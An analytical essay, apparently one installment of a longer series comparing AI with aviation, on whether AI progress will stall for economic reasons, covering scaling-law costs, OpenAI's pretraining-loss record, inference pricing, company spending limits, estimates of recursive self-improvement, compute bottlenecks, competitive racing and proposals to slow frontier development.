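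The fivefold figure matches Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of computing. Cost has probably grown more slowly, because computing gets cheaper. Still, such growth can't last. At fivefold a year, a cost of $10 billion would reach $1.25 trillion in three years, about 1% of the world's yearly output.

A developer can spread a large training bill over all its users, as an aircraft maker spreads the cost of a design over every plane it sells, so the bill is less of a problem than it looks. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and a $10 billion training bill would come to $12.50 for each of them. Working out how much better a model gets for that money is more difficult.

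### What the scaling law costs

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers score each prediction by the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). For example, given "I really like", a model might assign a probability of 25% to "chocolate". If that is the next word, the model's loss on it is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, is the average loss over many tokens, and lower is better.

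Loss falls smoothly as models grow, in a pattern called a scaling law. Developers measure it on small models and use it to predict how a far more expensive one will turn out. A common form is

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible error, which remains because no one can fully predict what a writer will say next. A and B set the size of the avoidable losses from having a finite network and finite data, and a and b set how quickly those losses shrink.

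Researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022 and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. They found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, with only 0.25 of that reducible.

Halving the term A/N^a takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving B/D^b takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as much data. Training takes about 6ND operations, so halving the whole reducible part takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91, times as much computing. Halving it twice takes 91^2, or about 8,300, times as much.

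In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI reanalyzed DeepMind's data, found errors in the original fit and got E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37 instead. With their values, each halving of the reducible part of the loss takes about 49 times as much computing. The best developers don't publish their current values, but any similar law implies steeply rising costs. By the reasoning that gave the best thickness for a cable, each unit of reduction in loss would have to become about a hundred times as valuable before halving the reducible part again was worth the money.

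### How better methods offset the cost

Developers also learn to train models more efficiently. Raffel cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is equivalent to getting 2.8 times as much computing each year at no extra cost. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the number of operations AI chips perform per dollar also doubles every two years.

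The next table combines these rates with the two versions of the scaling law, on the assumption that the estimate for performance also applies to loss.

| What improves | Effective computing, growth per year | Years to halve the reducible loss, 2022 values | Years, 2024 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods only | 2.8 times | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Methods and chips, with constant spending | 4 times | 3.3 | 2.8 |
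| Methods, with computing growing fivefold a year | 14 times | 1.7 | 1.5 |

If developers stopped increasing their spending, AI progress would continue at about half its current speed. It might slow further, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and a fixed budget would limit those too.

The eight-month figure may also be too optimistic. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it 44 times as efficient, so the computing needed halved about every 13 months. But Grok 4's training used about 50 million times as much computing as their largest runs, and some improvements help large models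 more than small ones. They also tested only public methods, and the leading developers have unpublished ones.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until recently, outsiders could not check how much the leading models' loss was still falling. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of its models' loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of their training. Pachocki argues that tracking loss is key to understanding progress in AI, and proposes that developers use it for shared safety standards.

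The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
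| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

These losses are lower than the E of 1.69 in DeepMind's formula because code is more predictable than ordinary writing. E for OpenAI's code is not public, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the remaining loss is reducible. The missing figure also makes it hard to estimate how much effort the progress took. Under the 2024 version of the scaling law, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 5 times as much effective computing if E is 0.3, and about 125 times as much if E is 0.65.

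METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. From a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would reach the 0.68–0.70 range in about five or six months at the new rate, or roughly three years at the old one.

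That is the opposite of a plateau, but it followed something like one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Part of this may be an artifact, because in 2024 OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the new tokens are longer on average. If each token covers 5% more text, a model with unchanged ability has a loss about 5% higher, so 0.91 becomes 0.96. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the loss figures understate progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

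*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, suggests a simple explanation for the acceleration. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to make larger training runs work, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of research at once, using computers it had bought in the meantime. If so, loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. The explanation fits the timing well, and nine months of data can't rule it out. Anthropic's loss has also been falling, according to the record it published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

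### What a small fall in loss is worth

A fall of 0.022 in a model's loss may be trivial. If a model becomes slightly better at predicting every token, so that each probability of 40% becomes 40.9%, its loss falls by 0.022 and probably nobody notices.

The same fall can also come from a few important tokens. In a program of 1,000 tokens, most are easy to predict, such as the end of a variable's name or a closing bracket. Perhaps ten depend on understanding what the program is for. If the model's probability of getting each of those ten right rises from 10% to 90%, its loss on them falls by ln 9, or 2.2. Averaged over all 1,000 tokens, that is again 0.022, but the model has gone from almost never writing the program correctly to doing so about a third of the time. (Nine-tenths multiplied by itself ten times is 35%.)

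The average loss doesn't distinguish between these cases. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Models can also become much more capable without any fall in loss. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The acceleration began in April 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely moving, so someone who looked only at the loss in 2025 would have missed most of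 the progress.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch in 2026, when loss fell suddenly but two capability indexes showed no matching acceleration. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long answers. A sevenfold acceleration in the fall of loss therefore doesn't imply an equal acceleration in usefulness.

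### Running costs and the fate of GPT-4.5

The closest match to Concorde's fuel bill is the cost of inference, because the developer pays it again for every answer. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, so twice as many parameters make every answer about twice as expensive. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those.)

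OpenAI released a very large model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, 30 and 15 times the prices for GPT-4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a giant, expensive model and said the company had run out of chips, so at first only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it. In April OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5, and it did so in July. It recommended that they use GPT-4.1 instead, which did as well or better on many tasks and cost $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written.

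Up to that point the story resembles Concorde's. But no airline ever offered Concorde's speed at an ordinary fare, whereas Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a regular product of 2026, has about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's models since then have gone further. So part of the flat stretch in OpenAI's record was probably an economic plateau. The company knew how to make a model that predicted text better, but few customers would pay for it until the cost came down.

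Running costs also affect how developers design models. Under the 2024 version of the scaling law, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters can match its loss if it trains on 2.6 times as much data. The smaller model takes 30% more compute to train but half as much to run, which is well worth it for a model that will answer billions of questions. Boeing made a similar choice when it used better wings to save fuel rather than to fly faster.

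### Cheap models close behind

Buyers who find the best model too expensive can wait for cheaper ones to improve. Raffel cites many reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had become useful for programming by July 2026. With the right tools, they were approaching the best closed models of late 2025, and they ran on ordinary home computers. Some large companies preferred cheaper models even earlier. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap.

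Unlike Boeing and Airbus, an AI developer may have only months to recover its investment before cheaper competitors catch up. Suppose it spends $10 billion on a model and has eight months before cheap models can do the same work. To recover the money, it has to earn $1.25 billion a month on top of its running costs. OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 averaged about $1.1 billion a month. Investment in better models could therefore stop even if customers valued the improvement at more than it cost, because most of the benefit would go to customers who waited for the cheap models.

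A counterargument comes from Pilz and colleagues, who point out that cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of performance, but also lets those with the biggest budgets reach a higher one. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by then the leaders had moved on to harder tasks. The leaders keep an advantage until there are no harder tasks that customers will pay for, and then followers catch up permanently. This has already happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

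### Companies that limit their spending

In 2026 many companies found they were spending more on AI than they had planned. *AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a skeptical blog post from June, collects examples. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had moved business customers from flat subscriptions to paying for each token. One small company's bill rose sevenfold on the first day. Uber's technology chief said the company had already used up its AI budget. Readers commenting on the post quote reports that Tesla limited most employees to $200 of AI spending a week unless they had approval, and that Red Hat limited its developers to $300 a month.

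The post's own explanation is that developers had been selling AI far below cost, so demand would collapse at realistic prices. It relies partly on a test in which a $200 monthly subscription bought $8,000 worth of tokens from Anthropic or $14,000 worth from OpenAI. But those amounts are based on list prices, not costs, and the test used each subscription to its limit, which most subscribers don't do. The post also mentions estimates that AI companies spend $8 to $14 for every dollar they earn. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which it also quotes, show costs of $34 billion, including research and marketing, and revenue of $13.07 billion. OpenAI was therefore losing a great deal of money, but it spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned, far less than those estimates.

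Willison reads the same bills as a sign that Anthropic and OpenAI have found products people want. Both readings have some merit. Some of the spending was plainly waste, since some teams at Tesla had ranked employees by how many tokens they used. But an engineer who costs $100 an hour has to save only two hours a week to justify spending $200 a week. Tesla's limit suggests that its managers doubted that spending above that level would pay for itself, or could not tell whether it did.

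A spending limit also holds back AI less than it does air travel. If the price of a given ability falls by two-thirds in a year, a Red Hat developer can buy three times as much of it for the same $300, or use a better model. A traveler with a fixed budget in 1976 could not expect to afford Concorde a few years later.

### Which customers want more

Raffel is right about simple requests. A better model can hardly improve a taco recipe or the answer to a routine customer question, so people will get these from whichever model is cheapest. Long tasks are different, because a stronger model can finish some that a weaker one can't, and a partly working program may be worth nothing. Research is the extreme case, since there is always another problem to work on.

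OpenAI's figures on its own staff show how high demand for AI can go. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400, according to OpenAI's November follow-up. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000 a year, as much as many researchers earn. It is also about 170 times Red Hat's monthly limit. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

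OpenAI reports that the median researcher's use of its coding agent grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department.

These figures overstate what an ordinary customer would pay. OpenAI's researchers don't pay the bill, the company's real cost is lower than the list price, and its work on AI may benefit unusually from AI. Not all the spending produced results. The agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only a quarter of the hardest programming tasks in the comparison. The growth also can't last, because at the rate Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the median would reach almost $10 million a day within a year. A slowdown alone therefore won't show that researchers have all the AI they want.

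Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that demand for reasoning AI, unlike demand for earlier uses of computing, has no natural limit. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in the world's data centers grew by 550%, but their electricity use rose by only about 6%, because chips became more efficient and people can watch only so much video. A reasoning model can always use more computing to reason for longer or check its work. Wiesner and colleagues therefore expect developers to use any gain in efficiency for more reasoning.

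Efficiency probably won't reduce AI's total energy use soon. But people won't necessarily pay for more computing because it gives better answers, just as they won't necessarily pay for the extra fuel that would make an aircraft fly faster. If each improvement costs ten times as much as the last, customers will stop paying at some point, even if they would like a better answer. When they stop depends on how fast the value of the work grows compared with its cost.

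A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests measuring this directly by comparing how quickly running costs double with how quickly the length of task that AI can complete doubles. Suppose a model does a four-hour task for $20, or $5 an hour. If its successor does an eight-hour task for $40, the hourly cost is unchanged and longer tasks remain cheap. If the successor costs $80 instead, the hourly cost has doubled to $10, and after four more such steps it reaches $160, which is more than most people earn in an hour.

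### What an economic plateau would look like

AI could stop improving for several reasons, and a flat graph of capabilities would not show which one was responsible. Prices and budgets would.

| Reason progress stops | Price of the best models | Spending on training | Better models that developers hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers don't value further gains | falls toward that of cheaper models | falls | some, which they can't sell at a profit |
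| Chips or electricity are short | rises | as high as supply allows | designs they can't run at scale |
| The methods stop working | stays high for any real gain | rises at first, with little result | none |
| Rules or agreements set a limit | stays high or rises | moves to whatever the rules don't cover | some, which they may not release |

The first row is the true economic plateau. The last row describes a restriction like the ban on supersonic flight over land, and such a restriction has become a practical possibility. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits on how low a model's loss can go, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan is open to this but warns that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that a limit on loss alone would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.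 If loss stops falling in 2027, developers may have agreed to stop lowering it.

In late 2026 the evidence did not fit the first row. Loss was falling quickly and the heaviest users were buying more. The spending limits at Tesla and Red Hat fit it slightly, but they came just after large price increases, and firms often set crude limits when a new cost surprises them. Investors are a bigger risk to continued spending. *AI's Affordability Crisis* quotes a Financial Times calculation of the returns five large technology companies could expect on their AI investments from 2025 to 2030. Even excluding all running costs, only Amazon's return was positive, at 7.2%, while Oracle's was −35.6%. These figures depend on revenue forecasts, which could easily be too low or too high. If the forecasts are about right, companies will cut spending well before customers have all the AI they want.

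The clearest sign of a lasting economic plateau would be a model that was withdrawn, as GPT-4.5 was, and never returned. If a developer offered a clearly more capable model and cut its price by 90% over the next two years, and customers with difficult work still preferred the older one, then AI would have reached the point that airliners reached around 1970.

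## What AI can do that aircraft and animals cannot

Airlines stopped paying for more speed around 1970, and AI's customers may one day stop paying for more ability. But unlike an airliner, an AI system can be copied for little more than the cost of running it, and it can help design other AI systems. Both differences could change where AI stops. Scarce resources and rivalry, two older influences, also affect the stopping point, with scarcity lowering it and rivalry raising it.

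### Copying a trained model

Each young albatross has to grow up and learn to fly, but a trained model is a file that its developer can copy and run on as many chips as it can get. Suppose a training run the size of Grok 4's takes 100 days and produces a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token (both figures are invented). At the same efficiency, the chips that trained the model could run about 2.9 million copies at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. Chips are usually less efficient at writing text than at training, so the real number might be a few hundred thousand.

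The total amount of mental work can therefore keep growing even if no copy gets any better. How much this helps depends on the problem. A thousand copies can answer a thousand customers' questions in the time one copy takes to answer one. Searching for a solution also divides well, provided that a correct solution is easy to recognize. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

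1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after a thousand attempts and 99% after five thousand. Mathematics suits repeated attempts because a computer can check a proof. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to produce OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A single agent working nonstop would need about a century to do the same amount of work.

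But copies of one model tend to fail at the same things. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance of solving the rest, ten copies will solve about 45% of the set and a billion copies will solve 50%. When nobody can check the answers, copies can vote, but this helps only if the model is usually right. If each copy has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of 101 independent copies will be right about 98% of the time. At 40%, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

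Copies of an AI can hardly divide up work in which each step depends on the last. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from adding copies, just as it limits the speedup from adding cores to a chip. A medical trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years, however many copies analyze the results.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that extra agents mostly add speed and help much less with harder problems. He notes that OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. At that rate, doubling the tokens adds about 7% more experiments. However, the number of experiments is a poor measure of their quality, and a shortage of chips may have limited it.

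Copying an AI model greatly increases the amount of work it can do, but not the difficulty of the problems it can solve. Copying also makes each improvement to the model more valuable, because the improvement applies to every copy.

### When AI improves AI

AI models now write much of the code for their successors and run many of the experiments. People call this recursive self-improvement. Progress does not necessarily speed up as a result, because improvements also tend to get harder to find.

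Suppose we measure ability in points. Each new point raises the amount of research that gets done in a month by a fraction g, and the next point takes more research than the last by a fraction h. If the last point took a time T, the next one takes

T × (1 + h)/(1 + g)

Progress speeds up only if g is larger than h. Suppose the first point takes a month and h is 15%. If g is 9%, each point takes about 5.5% longer than the last, and the fiftieth takes 14 months. If g is 20%, each point takes about 4% less time than the last, and the fiftieth takes less than four days. In theory, infinitely many points would arrive within two years in this second case.

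Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that such a runaway is possible only if the time for each loop rapidly approaches zero. Developers would have to train and test each successor in days, then minutes, then seconds. Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without such a runaway.

### Naam's estimate of the loop

Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He used a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues also concluded that the loop was too weak, though by less.

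Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index. One point corresponds to about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same ability from less training computation. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, which includes researchers and the chips they use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues infer that each 1% gain in efficiency raises the effort needed for the next gain by about 1%, which makes h about 15%.

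They have almost no direct evidence about g, so they try a generous figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. If that fourfold gain is spread over the 16 points, g is about 9% per point, compounded.

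The strength of the loop, s, is g divided by h. It has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating by itself. If s is below 1, the loop still amplifies progress, because a gain of one point leads to a further gain of s points, then s² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − s) points. The table applies these formulas to the fourfold figure and to a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. It assumes all these gains came over the same 16 points.

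| Total gain in productivity | Gain per point (g) | Strength of the loop (s) | Eventual pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.60 | 2.5 times |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.29 | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |

Naam's estimate implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which matches the last row. The first row is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and making engineers more productive does not speed up the rest of research equally.

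The value of h is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when one counts every stage of development. If research effort only tripled in that time, h would be about 7%, and a g of 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise judged that software had probably improved faster than research effort grew. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than it used to, and if efficiency isn't keeping up, h is higher than 15%.

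Naam's range is a reasonable reading of cautious figures, but the data do not justify much confidence in it. Two of the economists behind the model wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam also says he could be wrong and asks for better data.

### Measurements inside the companies

Within weeks, METR published better data. It had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal records and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted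 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The table's formula gives a loop strength of 0.5 for a doubled pace if AI caused all of the acceleration, and 0.44 if it caused 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is less than half after accounting for the extra chips that Anthropic probably gave its researchers. That would put the strength below 0.33. These figures are rough because the formula describes the eventual effect of a steady loop, and this one is changing. All of them are above Naam's range and well below 1.

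*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a more alarming conclusion from the same assessment. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. His conclusion holds only if the loop keeps getting stronger, as it has so far.

Other measurements also show rapid improvement from a modest level. Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) reports that Claude was leading more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which compares how well Claude and human researchers make research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 beat the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat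 them 64% of the time in April 2026. AI's poor judgment is therefore becoming a weaker reason to expect people to remain the bottleneck, though all these figures come from Anthropic.

Naam (2026) replied in November with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. An extrapolation from METR's benchmark gives almost 27 hours for the best models. OpenAI's internal data give about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. Comparing the same models narrows the gap, but only to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. One objection he answers is that some real tasks are impossible. If a fifth of what people ask for can't be done, even a perfect researcher could succeed at no more than 80% of it.

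### Research that needs chips

Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. AI became very good at mathematics by trying many ideas from neighboring fields on well-defined problems, and Patel argues that the same approach works even better in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model.

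Testing a training method costs far more than checking a proof, however. It may take thousands of chips for weeks, and some methods help only at large scale. If progress depends on both researchers and chips, adding automated researchers alone brings diminishing returns. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (chips for research)^0.45

Four times as much labor with the same chips then gives only 2.1 times as much progress. Economists don't know how well labor can replace chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) analyzed data from four AI companies in two ways. One analysis found that labor can substitute for chips fairly easily, and the other found that it hardly can.

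AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI learns to make one of them more efficient. A tenfold improvement in that process makes training as a whole about 1.8 times as efficient, and even an infinite improvement would only double training's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then slows again unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

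More money can relieve the shortage of chips. The simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a second loop, in which better AI raises economic output and the output pays for more research. With software research fully automated and other research 5% automated, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, but the result means that a software loop too weak to sustain itself might keep going with help from the rest of the economy.

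### When output depends on physical work

AI could also keep improving and find that its customers have little use for the improvement, because they lack something else. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into physical production P and intelligence production I. Total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on physical production, and ρ determines how easily one kind of production can replace the other. Economists usually express this ease as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). The two kinds are complements, like a cook and a recipe, when the elasticity is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1.

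Each sector has its own capital and workers:

P = [aKp^r + (1 − a)Lp^r]^(1/r)

I = [m^(1 − q)Ki^q + (1 − m)^(1 − q)Li^q]^(θ/q)

Kp is physical capital, such as trucks and buildings, and Ki is AI. Lp and Li are the workers in the physical and intelligence sectors, who can move between the two. m is the share of mental tasks that AI can do, and a and r play the same roles in the physical sector as τ and ρ do in the whole economy. Kording and Marinescu assume that AI easily replaces workers in mental tasks (q is above 0) and that doubling every input to the intelligence sector at most doubles its output (θ is at most 1).

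If ρ is negative, I^ρ shrinks toward zero as intelligence grows, and output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × P. The table shows output as intelligence grows, with physical production fixed at 1 and equal weights on the two.

| Intelligence | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.7 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
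| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 266 |
| No limit | 2 | 5 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an extra unit of intelligence is worth a thirtieth as much when there are ten units as when there is one. Buyers would then lose interest in better AI long before it reached any physical limit.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between physical work and machine intelligence, which nobody has measured. For their main case, Kording and Marinescu use the value for labor and capital in manufacturing, which is probably between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.9 the two sectors would still be complements, but the ceiling would be 512 times present output, too high to matter for a long time.

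The evidence that extra intelligence brings small returns is also indirect. Kording and Marinescu note that the highest earners score slightly lower on tests of cognitive ability than people who earn just less than they do. They also cite a study of gifted children that turned away two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. Such comparisons cover only the narrow range of human ability, and the second may be better evidence about IQ tests than about intelligence. Kording and Marinescu's figures on chatbots come mostly from 2024, before AI could do long tasks.

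### Robots and physical production

The model's ceiling is a multiple of physical production, so AI would raise the ceiling if it increased that production. Kording and Marinescu expect this to happen slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or roughly 5% a year, while the price of having AI do a given task was halving about every six months. The capital that American businesses use has grown by only 3.4% a year since 1987, a rate that doubles it about every 21 years.

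Most factory robots repeat a few movements because programming them for anything else is expensive. Better AI could make a robot useful for many more jobs even if it still cost $20,000. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which AI and robots build more chips, which run more AI. If robots could also build robots and factories, physical production could double much faster than every 21 years.

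AI can also improve the design of physical equipment. A smarter controller gets only a little more from an existing solar panel, but a researcher who finds a better material can raise the output of every panel made afterward. In the model, such improvements count as growth in physical production. Kording and Marinescu's ceiling therefore probably describes the years just after a jump in AI better than the following decades. How long that early period lasts depends mainly on how quickly people and machines can build things.

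### Paying to be ahead

Buyers normally stop when the next improvement costs more than it is worth. Rivals may not, because each also pays to avoid falling behind. Suppose two AI companies share a market that yields $100 billion in profit, before the cost of any new model. A better model would raise the total to $110 billion but cost $30 billion to develop. A company without rivals would not develop it. But if only one of the two has the better model, it takes 80% of the market. These are their profits in billions of dollars, with company A's first:

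| | B keeps its old model | B develops a new one |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its old model | 50, 50 | 22, 58 |
| A develops a new one | 58, 22 | 25, 25 |

A and B each earn more by developing the new model, whatever the other does, so both develop it and each earns $25 billion instead of $50 billion. Together they spend $60 billion on an improvement that brings in $10 billion.

Whether companies race depends on how much of the market the leader takes. If the leader got only 60%, a company that developed the new model alone would earn $36 billion instead of $50 billion, so neither company would develop it. Cheap models that catch up within months weaken the incentive to race by reducing the leader's share. A company has a stronger reason to race if it expects self-improvement to turn a small lead into a permanent one. Noah Smith's introduction to Naam's September essay includes a post about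 OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who reportedly said the company ranks AI's ability to do AI research above making models that sell.

Governments also compete, and their air forces once paid for aircraft that flew three times as fast as airliners. RAND, an American research institute, has published a strategy for the United States to secure an advantage over other countries on the way to superintelligence, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. A government may pay for a lead that no customer would buy, although air forces stopped paying for such aircraft once missiles and satellites did the job better.

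### Slowing down deliberately

In the two-company example, both would gain from an agreement to keep their old models, but each would be tempted to break it. A company that developed the new model alone would earn an extra $8 billion, so a penalty above that would remove the temptation. If inspectors caught only half of violations, the penalty would have to exceed $16 billion.

Proposals to "pace the frontier", or deliberately slow the development of the most advanced AI, became common in 2026. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments in September to prepare for an intelligence explosion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down that same month. METR then found that Anthropic had been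 speeding up. A company can sincerely call for a slowdown while speeding up because, as in the example, each company would prefer that both hold back but loses by holding back alone.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate over pacing should center on self-improvement, since AI is improving very quickly without a runaway loop. But the reason for a limit affects its design. A rule aimed at self-improvement might restrict the chips that companies use for research, which Tadepalli's analysis supports, while leaving the companies free to serve customers. Restricting research would not be enough if the worry is what AI can already do.

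Local opposition may slow AI without any such agreement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data center projects were canceled in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected. But developers can often build elsewhere, just as Concorde's operators could fly over the sea.

A limit on AI would also be harder to enforce than the ban on supersonic flight over land. People on the ground can hear a sonic boom, but a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside the data center. RAND's strategy therefore includes developing technology to verify compliance with possible agreements, although its aims also include an American lead.
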